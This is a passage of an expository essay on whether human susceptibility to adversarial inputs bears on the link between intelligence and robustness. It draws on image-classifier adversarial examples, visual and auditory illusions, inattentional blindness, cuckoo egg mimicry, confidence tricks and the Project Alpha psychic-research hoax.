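# Human susceptibility to adversarial inputs and what it implies about intelligence and robustness

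## What it means to fool a mind in the worst case

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or built to make a mind or a machine err. Examples include a phishing email, a forged banknote, and a photograph of a panda that a program has altered, by an amount too small to see, so that an image-recognition system labels it a gibbon. Fog that leads drivers to misread road signs is a difficult input but not an adversarial one, because nobody designed it to mislead them.

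People fall for many inputs of this kind, and people are also the most general intelligence of which anyone has long experience. It is therefore unclear what to expect of capable minds in general. Perhaps a mind that becomes capable enough comes to resist even the worst input an adversary can find. Or perhaps such resistance is a separate achievement, which intelligence does not bring with it. (Intelligence here means capability: how well and how widely a mind performs tasks under ordinary conditions.)

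Researchers disagree about whether humans are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, partly because they count different things. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, list human adversarial vulnerability among the myths of vision science. They mean tiny changes to arbitrary photographs, and they know of none that work on people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count anything an adversary supplies, so they can cite camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors as proof that human defenders are fallible too. The two positions are compatible. The rest of the disagreement is about evidence, because nobody can search a brain for errors the way an engineer can search a program.

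### Average cases and worst cases

Average-case accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, not chosen by an adversary, that a system handles correctly. Worst-case robustness means staying correct on every input an attacker can reach within a stated budget. A few hundred random inputs are often enough to estimate average-case accuracy, but they provide almost no information about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an adversary who looks for one may find it quickly.

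Let L(f(x), y) be the penalty when system f receives input x and the right answer is y. Average-case performance is the mean of L over ordinary inputs. Worst-case performance is the mean of the largest L that an attacker can cause for each input by replacing x with any x′ within distance ε of it. The worst case is hard to compute because it requires a search around every input.

A classifier that rarely errs on ordinary inputs can fail on almost all inputs chosen to fool it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one of the simplest kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. The researchers then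 shifted every value by 0.25, up or down, in whichever direction pushed the total towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can read the altered digits without difficulty. A more capable neural network misread only 0.94% of ordinary digits, but networks of its kind misread 89.4% of altered ones.

If the average weight has size m, then 784 shifts of 0.25 that all push the total the same way move it by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are of equal size, they typically move the total by about 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m. Deliberately chosen shifts therefore move the total about 28 times as far as random ones, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of input values. Ordinary test inputs almost never line up with the weights in this way, so a good test score does not reveal the vulnerability.

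Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong image classifiers trained this way. The best labels 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The weakest falls from 71.0% to 42.2%. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, because a better attack could only lower them.

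### What counts as a mistake

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) defines an adversarial image as one that someone designed to cause a mistake. The paper rejects two other definitions because they would rule out images that fool people. If an adversarial image were one that a machine labels differently from people, it could never fool a human, because the human answer would be correct by definition. If the change had to be invisible, an altered picture of a cat that made a viewer see a dog would not qualify, because the viewer would have perceived the change.

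Calling a response a mistake requires a standard of correctness. Arithmetic settles whether a number is prime, and the facts settle whether a bank sent a suspected phishing email. A standard is harder to set for an altered photograph, because it no longer shows any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues use the label people gave the original, assuming that a small change doesn't affect the photograph's true category.

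That assumption is open to challenge. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks that succeeded within 8 steps out of 255, a usual benchmark limit, and found that they "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images which fool the best networks often fool people too. When the change is large, there is some case for saying that the picture has become a picture of something else, so neither the viewer nor the network is wrong. But applying that argument to every change would bring back the definition under which people are always right. It is more workable to keep the original label as the standard and state how large a change the attacker was allowed.

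Wichmann and Geirhos add the condition that an attacker must be able to start from any photograph and steer it to any category, which is what makes adversarial images alarming in networks. Pictures that are merely hard to recognise do not meet this condition. Neither do ambiguous drawings such as the duck-rabbit or the known visual illusions, each of which depends on one particular arrangement of shapes. Having excluded all of these, they propose the "crocodile conjecture", which holds that no change of at most 1% of the brightness range per value will make a person classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. A standard network fails this test. They say the conjecture could be refuted by a forced-choice experiment, in which participants must answer either "banana" or "crocodile", with the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The conjecture is precise and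 may well be true, but it covers only one limit on the size of the change and one kind of attack, so it does not address the methods a swindler uses to deceive people.

### Threat models and budgets

No mind is robust against every attack. An attacker can drug a guard or threaten the guard's family. Similarly, an intruder can alter the numbers stored in a neural network, which is one of the cases that Carlini and colleagues set aside. An attacker who can change the banana photograph without limit can replace it with a photograph of a crocodile. We therefore learn nothing about a particular mind from the mere fact that some attack defeats it.

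A useful claim of robustness therefore comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change, what they may try and how often, and what their goal is. A targeted attack must produce a particular error, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Gilmer and colleagues want a threat model in which neither side has a practical strategy that always wins, and they order the attacker's options from narrow to wide. In the narrowest case, the attacker is given an input and may make only undetectable changes. In a wider one, the attacker may use any input that looks genuine to a person, roughly as an invoice forger does. Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first and whether the game repeats. A fraudster who can telephone a thousand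 employees gets many more attempts than one who can send a single letter. For this reason, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

For images, the perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the original, and the perturbation budget ε is its largest permitted size. Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation δ: square the change to every value, add the squares, take the root. If none of the d values changes by more than ε∞, the sum of squares is at most d·ε∞², and therefore

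‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε∞·√d.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. Files usually store each value in steps from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 2 steps becomes 2/255, and 2/255 × 388 ≈ 3.

| Largest change per value | Share of the full range | Largest possible ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.8% | 3.0 |
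| 4 steps | 1.6% | 6.1 |
| 8 steps | 3.1% | 12.2 |
| 16 steps | 6.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 steps | 12.5% | 48.7 |

These budgets cover the main experiments on people. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 steps, and Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested budgets from 16 down to 2. Their pictures were larger, at least 256 by 256 pixels, which raises the ℓ2 limits by at least 14%. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, set their budgets in ℓ2 instead and focused on lengths up to 30. They put the typical distance between two unrelated photographs at about 130.

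The conversion works in only one direction. An ℓ2 length of 30 changes every value by about 20 steps if spread evenly, but an attacker could also use it to turn 300 pixels from black to white and leave the other 49,876 unchanged.

### Why measured human vulnerability is a lower bound

How well an attacker can search depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target's inner workings. If the target is a neural network, the attacker can use them to compute the gradient, which shows how fast the network's error would grow if a given pixel value rose slightly. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims the result back to the budget and repeats, sometimes thousands of times. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most submit inputs and record the answers. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs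 Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box attacks measure robustness most accurately because they are the strongest. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

A black-box attacker can also build an attack against another system and hope that it works on the target, an effect called transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured transfer by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training one network on each. Perturbations built against the first network made it misread every test digit. The second network misread 5.9% of the same images, compared with 2.4% under random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the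 second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% under equally strong noise.

The second network was no more robust than the first. When the researchers built slightly smaller perturbations against it directly, it misclassified every image. Testing it only on the images made for the first network would have given an error rate of 5.9%, when the true worst case was 100%.

Researchers who experiment on people can't be sure they have found the worst attack. Wichmann and Geirhos note that human perception is noisy, depends on what the person has just seen, and provides no gradient. Experimenters either design images to fool networks that partly resemble the visual system or search by trial and error, using the limited number of answers volunteers will give. They can measure the error rate only for the attacks they find, and the worst attack within the same budget would be at least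 as effective. Gaziv and colleagues therefore call their results "lower bound estimates". That label is correct only if the attack caused the errors, rather than inattention or a degraded image, so these experiments need controls with equally large but harmless changes. A lower bound also doesn't show how much higher the true worst-case error rate is, so a small measured effect is compatible with either a large hidden weakness or none.

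This affects a common argument for human superiority. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that making a good visual illusion takes great skill, while one step along the gradient fools a network on many images. That is true, but some of the difference must be due to access, since illusion makers have never had gradients for the human visual system.

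### The early belief in human immunity

Szegedy and colleagues began the study of adversarial examples in its present form and gave them their name. They chose a photograph and a wrong label, then used an optimisation program to search for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give that label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, or under two steps out of 255.

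They were puzzled that a network could do so well on new photographs and so badly on near-copies of them. They tentatively suggested that adversarial images are so rare that a test set never contains one, yet lie close to almost every ordinary image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, finding that wrong answers fill broad, continuous regions. An attacker therefore needs only a step in roughly the right direction, so the attack takes little computation, which also helps to explain transfer. This explanation has held up better, at least for simple networks. Daniely and Mehalel have since proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) that a single gradient step is enough, with high probability, even in a broad class of image networks with random weights.

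In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but fail on other inputs. People still saw a panda in the altered pictures, and many researchers took this to mean that the brain had something that networks lacked. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, wrote that the models were "missing a fundamental ingredient that is implemented in the brain". They tried to supply it by training networks to work in a switch-like way, as the branches of nerve cells seem to. On handwritten digits, their best network kept 98.45% accuracy under a standard attack that left an ordinary one with 5.62%. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied the same year that the attack had failed for numerical reasons, and that a corrected version worked.

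The belief that people are immune to adversarial images mattered because, as Elsayed and colleagues explain, the brain had already served as an existence proof: people recognise objects, so a machine that recognises objects must be possible. If people were also immune to adversarial images, then robust recognition must be possible too, and engineers could hope to copy it. But the evidence for immunity was thin. It came from showing people images optimised to fool networks, and nobody had yet optimised images to fool people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) raised a further doubt, that viewers might miss the smallest perturbations because their eyesight is not sharp enough, whatever concepts they use to classify what they see. When Elsayed and colleagues prepared the first direct experiment, published in 2018, they still described human immunity as the current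 understanding and added that no one had tested it thoroughly.

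## Before 2013: illusions, overlooked objects and deception in nature

The researchers who believed people were immune to adversarial images knew that people misperceive things. Psychologists had catalogued visual illusions since the nineteenth century, and biologists had described animals that live by deceiving others. These researchers seldom treated such failures as evidence about worst-case robustness, but the failures bear on it directly, and later experiments have measured several of them.

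### Illusions as good guesses

In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing is a kind of unconscious inference. The image on the retina fits many possible scenes, such as a small object nearby or a large one far away. In his account, the visual system settles on the scene that past experience makes most plausible, and an illusion occurs when that interpretation is wrong.

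Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned this idea into a calculation for moving objects. They used Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

The prior is how common a given velocity is in the world. The likelihood is how probable the eye's measurements would be if the object had that velocity. Their product is proportional to the posterior, which is how probable the velocity is given the measurements. Weiss and colleagues assumed that the measurements are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones.

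Suppose that objects' horizontal velocities follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees of visual angle per second, and that the eye's measurement m of an object's velocity has a random error with standard deviation σ. The best guess of the true velocity is then m × 100/(100 + σ²). For a vivid object with σ = 5, this is 0.8m. For a faint one with σ = 10, it is 0.5m, so the faint object seems slower even if both move at the same speed. People make this mistake in experiments, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that it may be why drivers speed up in fog.

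Halving the measurement minimizes the average error for faint objects. The typical error (root mean squared error) is about 7 degrees per second, compared with 10 for an observer who takes the measurement at face value. But an adversary can choose which objects to show. If the faint object always moves at 30 degrees per second, the observer who halves the measurement typically guesses around 15 and has a typical error of about 16, while the other observer's error is still 10. The best rule for ordinary inputs is therefore worse than a cruder rule for an input chosen against it. A more intelligent observer with the same eyes could not improve on the average result. To avoid the error, the observer would need better measurements or a reason to suspect that someone had chosen the stimulus, since the usual frequencies would then no longer apply.

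The model also explains why a thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both. Each edge alone reveals only the movement at right angles to it, so the direction is ambiguous. The preference for slow motion then has more influence when the image is faint. Earlier theories needed different rules for different cases, but the Bayesian model has one adjustable number, and no setting of it reverses the pattern.

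The evidence for the model had gaps. Weiss and colleagues adjusted that number by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence that slow motions are more common. They also found that the simplest version of the model got some effects of contrast wrong. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, later inferred both the noise and the prior from people's judgements of speed. Many other illusions still lack an agreed explanation of this kind.

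### Whether knowledge protects

The German psychiatrist Franz Müller-Lyer published the best-known illusion of length in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, with fins that fold back along the line, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The second line looks longer, even after a viewer has measured both and confirmed that they are equal.

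Knowledge therefore changes what people say about the figure but not how it looks to them. It protects them from error if they recognise the situation and have a ruler, but it works less well against an adversary who adapts. Someone could redraw the figure with lines that really differ in length, and having learned that "the lines are always equal" would lead a viewer to the wrong answer.

Knowledge is even less help when the senses have discarded the relevant information. The human retina has three types of cone cell for colour vision, and each type responds to a weighted sum of the light at different wavelengths. If an instrument measures a light at 31 wavelengths, it records 31 numbers I₁ to I₃₁. The cones reduce them to three:

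rₖ = Σⱼ sₖⱼIⱼ, for k = 1, 2, 3,

where sₖⱼ is the sensitivity of cone type k at wavelength j. Any change to the light that leaves all three sums the same is invisible. There are 31 − 3 = 28 independent directions in which such changes can go, although no wavelength can have less than zero light. Lights or surfaces that differ physically but look identical are called metamers. A screen exploits this when it mixes red and green light to produce a yellow that matches the yellow of a single wavelength.

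Metamers are in a sense the reverse of the altered panda, in which a change that people could not see led the network to give a different answer. Metamers look the same to people even though an instrument can detect the difference between them. For example, a forger who matches the color of an ink under one lamp has found a metamer. Someone who looks at the ink only under that lamp cannot discover the mismatch by reasoning, but may see it under a different lamp.

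### How common illusions are

A sceptic can object that illusions are rare, that specialists make them by hand, and that they do not resemble small changes to natural images. *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* (Guan and Valiant, 2019) tested the first objection using the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. For example, a recording of "baa" can sound like "vaa" or "gaa" when the video shows someone mouthing "vaa". Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, the effect persists when people know about it. It also fits Helmholtz's account, since lips and sound normally agree, so combining them makes sense.

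Guan and Valiant drew 200 words from a collection of novels, with common words more likely to be picked. Their preliminary tests suggested that 147 of the words contained sounds they could disguise. They paired an unaltered recording of each of these words with a video of the speaker saying something slightly different. Twenty volunteers watched half of the clips and only listened to the other half. They misheard 10.0% of the words from sound alone and 24.8% with the misleading video. If such videos have no effect on the remaining 53 words, the average increase across all 200 is about 11 percentage points.

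Sentences give listeners more context, but many were vulnerable too. Guan and Valiant picked 32 short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected people to mishear when shown misleading videos. They recruited 1,306 people online and discarded 112 who ignored the instructions. The error rate was 13.4% with the original videos and 32.8% with the misleading ones. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". Some of this increase may come from losing accurate lip movements, which help listeners, because the comparison was with genuine video rather than sound alone. The error rate rose by more than 10 points for 23 sentences. Those 23 make up 8% or 12% of the sentences sampled, since the paper gives the sample size as 300 in one place and 200 in another.

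These results count against the claim that illusions are rare, at least for speech, and weaken the claim that making them takes special skill. A simple statistical model predicted how well the illusion would work on new words, with a correlation of 0.57, using only which vulnerable sounds a word contained and where. Guan and Valiant also searched 5,000 computer-spoken words for ones that resembled the recording that some people hear as "Laurel" and others as "Yanny". They tested the five most promising on 15 people, who disagreed about what they heard in all five. One altered recording of "worlds" sounded like "worlds" to five people, like "yikes" or something similar to four, and like "nights" or "lights" to six.

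The third part of the objection still stands. Guan and Valiant acknowledge that their clips are not the human equivalent of adversarial images, because a voice dubbed onto the wrong lips is not close to anything people ordinarily encounter. They also counted any mishearing as a success, so the attack was untargeted. The experiment shows that attackers could cause errors across much of everyday speech, but not that tiny changes to arbitrary inputs would cause them.

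### Overlooked objects

People also miss things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Viewers had to count the passes made by one team. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players and stayed in view for 5 seconds. The researchers tested 228 people and excluded the results of 36, mostly because they already knew about such experiments or had trouble counting. Of the other 192, 46% did not notice the woman or the gorilla.

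The share of viewers who missed the intruder varied greatly with the conditions. It was 58% when the researchers superimposed separate, partly transparent films, and 33% when everyone appeared in a single ordinary film. A harder counting task raised the share from 36% to 55%. The gorilla was black, and 73% of those watching the white team missed it, compared with only 42% of those watching the black team. An adversary could exploit this by keeping the target busy and sending in someone who resembles whatever the target is ignoring. Stage magicians exploit the same weakness. In the most famous version, the gorilla stops and thumps its chest, but only 12 people took part in that test, and half of them missed it.

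Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, found that people who notice an unexpected object do so soon after it appears, and that doubling or tripling its time in view makes almost no difference to whether people notice it. In *But Did You See the Gorilla*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel in which even viewers who were watching for the gorilla overlooked other unexpected events.

"Blindness" may be too strong a word. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five online experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged the arms of a cross while a red line briefly appeared to one side, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is the score expected if about 27% of them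 knew the answer and the rest guessed. So some of the information gets through, and people are cautious about reporting it. This matters for theories of consciousness, but it makes little practical difference when a guard sees something and does not act.

Experts make the same mistake in their own field. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) recounts that only four radiologists and none of the study's untrained participants noticed it. Eye tracking showed that most radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

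The radiologists who missed the gorilla may not have made an error, because their task was to find nodules and a gorilla has no bearing on a patient's health. An article in National Geographic argues that this kind of selective attention is what makes expert radiologists useful.

That defence does not work for a study by Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, which used signs of disease instead of a gorilla. According to the University of Utah, they asked 50 radiologists to check seven chest scans for lung cancer. The last scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and an abnormal lymph node. The mass was missed by 66% of the radiologists, and the lymph node by 30%. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists were told to look for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph node. The radiologists clearly knew how to recognise a tumour, but what they noticed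 depended heavily on what they had been told to look for, so whoever sets the task can influence what experts miss.

Experience did not predict which radiologists noticed the mass, but it helps in some other settings. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. General cognitive ability seems to matter less. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little relationship between noticing unexpected objects and standard measures of cognitive ability, including fluid intelligence.

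This is some of the most direct evidence that people can be more capable without being more resistant to error. However, each participant can face only one truly unexpected object, because they are on the lookout afterwards. A single yes-or-no result is a poor measure of a person's general tendency, so a real relationship could have gone undetected. The comparison also covers only differences among people, so it is weak evidence about minds far more capable than any human.

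### Cuckoos and their hosts

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that an animal responds to more strongly than to the natural one it resembles. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, cites experiments in which herring gulls preferred a model egg to one of their own because it was slightly larger and more finely speckled. A plausible explanation is that gulls never encountered eggs outside the natural range, so natural selection did not limit the preference. The simple classifier that mistook altered 3s for 7s had a similar weakness, as it relied on features that worked for ordinary digits but that an attacker could exaggerate.

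The common cuckoo tricks other birds into raising its young. The female removes an egg from another bird's nest and replaces it with her own in less than ten seconds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and throws the remaining eggs out of the nest. Because hosts reject odd-looking eggs, cuckoos evolve better imitations, which in turn leads hosts to evolve finer discrimination. Over many generations, this process finds eggs that deceive hosts, much as a computer search finds inputs that fool a neural network.

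Resistance to this deception has a cost. Davies gives a calculation for reed warblers, which lay four eggs on average. A warbler that accepts every egg raises four chicks' worth of eggs if there is no cuckoo and none if there is. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. When it picks correctly, it also breaks half an egg of its own on average, leaving 2.5. Its expected payoff in a nest with a cuckoo egg is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. Without a cuckoo, its mistakes reduce the payoff from 4 to 3.6. If p is the share of nests that contain a cuckoo egg, rejection is better when

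1.75p + 3.6(1 − p) > 4(1 − p),

which happens when p is above about 19%. Below that, a warbler does better on average by letting itself be fooled.

The rate of cuckoo parasitism across Britain was about 6%. Warblers at Davies's study sites accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but rejected 56% of them when the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. This fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence of an adversary should increase suspicion.

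Birds' defences also reflect their history with cuckoos. Species that cuckoos can't use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely reject strange eggs. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change and thinks individual birds adjusted their behaviour.

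Other birds keep their defences for much longer. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied the red-billed leiothrix in China, where it lives alongside cuckoos, and in Hawaii, which has no cuckoos and where people introduced the bird about a century earlier. They put white clay eggs into nests. The birds rejected all 19 eggs in China and all 17 in Hawaii, not counting one deserted nest in each place. These samples are too small to rule out a modest decline in rejection, but they do rule out a collapse. Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the behaviour may do the birds little harm, which makes sense if they recognise plain white eggs easily and rarely make mistakes.

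*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (2011) explains that a host can also defend itself by evolving eggs that are harder to imitate. The leiothrix seems to have done this as well as becoming better at spotting differences. The brightness and colour intensity of its eggs varied more between nests in China than in Hawaii, and some features were more consistent within a nest, so a cuckoo in China has a harder time producing an egg that will pass in many nests. The Hawaiian birds had partly lost this protection, even though they still rejected the clay eggs.

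These defences can be very narrow. Davies reports that common cuckoo hosts that reject odd eggs never reject the cuckoo chick, even though its mouth is much redder than those of their own young. They keep feeding it as it grows to six times their weight.

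## Confidence tricks and deceived experts before AI

A swindler can listen to a victim's doubts and change the story the same day, whereas cuckoos need many generations to evolve an egg that deceives a particular host. Swindlers also choose whom to approach and face no set limit on what they say or show. Laboratory studies of illusions leave all of this out. The evidence on swindlers comes mostly from case histories, official inquiries and surveys, which are less exact than laboratory studies but describe an attacker with far fewer constraints.

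### The stages of a confidence trick

In the early twentieth century, American swindlers ran a racket called the wire, which the linguist David Maurer described in *The Big Con* (1940). They told the victim, whom they called the "mark", that a corrupt telegraph official could delay the results of horse races for a few minutes, long enough to bet on a horse that had already won. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who was interested in how people adapt to failure, set out the phases of such tricks in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952).

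First, a gang member called the roper befriends the mark. The roper dresses well and seems to know the right people. Clothes and manners are usually fair evidence of who someone is, and a person who investigated every pleasant stranger would have little time for anything else. In some versions of the con, the roper and the mark find a wallet and return it to its apparently wealthy owner, who insists on repaying them with a tip. Returning favours and accepting thanks is usually a good habit too, because it helps people get on with others.

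The mark then hears about the delayed results. Goffman points out that the betting is fixed against him. Because the mark believes he is joining a fraud, he can hardly ask a lawyer or a policeman for an opinion.

Next the mark places a small bet and wins real money. This stage exploits his habit of learning from experience. If he is cautious, he may ask for a second trial, and he will win that too. But the gang decides how each trial ends, so even after a hundred wins he could not predict what will happen when he stakes his savings. The same problem arises when someone judges an image classifier by its score on ordinary photographs.

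For the large bet, the roper takes the mark to a betting shop where the clerks and other customers all belong to the gang. The customers are betting heavily, and betting on the race is about to close. Copying a crowd and acting before a chance disappears are both sensible when the crowd and the deadline are real. The gang then stages an accident. In one version, an accomplice tells the mark to "place" everything on a horse, and the mark bets on it to win. The horse comes second, and the accomplice pretends to be horrified, because in American racing a bet "to place" pays out on a second-place finish. The loss looks like a misunderstanding, and some marks went to find more money.

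Most marks go home quietly, but some want to call the police. One of the gang may therefore stay behind to console the mark, which swindlers called cooling him out. Goffman thinks the size of the loss explains only part of the anger. He says many marks see themselves as shrewd in business, and joining the scheme commits them further to that belief. As they become certain that they cannot lose, they also give up the excuses that would normally protect them from a failure. Marks are reluctant to complain, which helps the gang, because they would have to admit to being easy victims and, in this case, would-be cheats.

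The computer scientist Frank Stajano and the magician Paul Wilson drew up a more general list of such weaknesses in *Understanding scam victims* (2009), which studied tricks that Wilson had re-created for the BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*. The seven principles in their revised version, published in 2011, are distraction, obedience to authority, following the herd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time pressure. The wire relies on most of them. The list is a good guide to what swindlers do, but it does not show how well each method works, because Stajano and Wilson started from tricks with a record of success and nobody counted the people who walked away. Goffman's remarks about the pride of marks likewise rest on observation and anecdote.

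A mark could have exposed the wire without being cleverer than the gang, just by placing the small trial bet with a bookmaker of his own choosing. The gang could not have arranged for him to win there, so he would have won only by luck.

### Two magicians in a physics laboratory

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for research on psychic powers, according to *Project Alpha* in The Skeptic's Dictionary. Peter Phillips, a physicist, directed the new laboratory and chose to study people who seemed to bend metal by thought. Two of his volunteers, Steve Shaw, aged 18, and Michael Edwards, aged 17, were magicians working with James Randi, a well-known magician who exposed fake psychics, on a hoax Randi called Project Alpha.

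Their methods were simple. A *Washington Post* article, reprinted in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), describes more than 120 hours of experiments. In one, Edwards took a stapled envelope into a quiet room to "concentrate" on the picture inside. He pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put the staples back, but dropped one in the dark and could not find it. Just before the researchers opened the envelope, he asked to feel it again, announced what the picture was and tore the envelope open himself to hide the missing staple. The researchers recorded a success. On another occasion, the young men bent a metal rod before laying it in its mould, then turned it slowly so that it seemed to bend in front of the observers.

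Randi had advised Phillips to guard against such tricks by putting only one object at a time in front of a volunteer and never letting the volunteer change the procedure. He also recommended having a magician present and offered to come at his own expense. Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without him. During the project, Randi sent 22 letters of warning to the people he was hoaxing. By his account, the laboratory table was usually littered with spoons and keys, which the researchers identified by paper tags on loops of string. Shaw and Edwards swapped the tags after the researchers had measured the objects, so that a spoon seemed to have changed shape when it was a different spoon. Permanently marking each spoon or allowing only one object at a time would have prevented this trick.

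At one point Phillips was "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. In the summer of 1981, he heard a rumour that Shaw and Edwards were fakes, and sceptical colleagues criticised his videotape at a conference. He followed Randi's advice, and the effects stopped. The laboratory ended its work with the two in 1982, and Randi announced the hoax in January 1983.

The laboratory has a reasonable defence. Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive of articles about the affair, stresses that his team corrected its own mistake and that its later experiments were free of fraud. The team never announced that it had proof of psychic powers, although Phillips acknowledges that it added words such as "apparently" to its first report only after talking to Randi. Krippner (2016), reviewing the archive, cites a letter in which Randi himself suggested starting with loose controls and tightening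 them gradually. That is a sensible way to avoid missing a real effect, provided that nobody believes the early results, but Phillips's 80% suggests that he had come to believe them.

Stanley Krippner, who was president of the Parapsychological Association when Randi revealed the hoax, also describes some missed clues. Shaw and Edwards once climbed through a laboratory window at night and left signs of psychic activity for the staff to find. The correct explanation came up when Phillips consulted a colleague, but he did not pass it on to his staff because he could see no motive for such a prank. Krippner visited with another researcher in February 1982 and suggested to Shaw and Edwards that Randi might have planted them. They made a joke and changed the subject. Randi had told them to confess if anyone asked directly, but nobody did. Real swindlers don't follow such a rule, so in this respect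 Alpha was easier to detect than an ordinary fraud.

Physics prepares people well for errors in their instruments but poorly for a subject who cheats when they look away. Shaw and Edwards knew far less science than Phillips, but they had practised deception, the one skill that mattered here. The same staff stopped being fooled once they changed their procedures, which suggests that the weakness lay in their method and had little to do with their intelligence.

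Alpha had its own weaknesses as an experiment. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, writing in Zetetic Scholar in 1987, objected that Randi had not explained how the pair produced every effect, so readers had to take his word for some. Truzzi thought it reasonable to do so, but a few people disagreed. Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist who had tested Shaw, still maintained that some of the effects might have been genuine. Truzzi found a precedent for this reaction from the 1880s, when S. J. Davey held fake séances for psychical researchers, who afterwards wrote down what they had seen. Some described events that had not happened, and some still insisted that spirits had been at work after Davey and his collaborator, Richard Hodgson, told them the truth.

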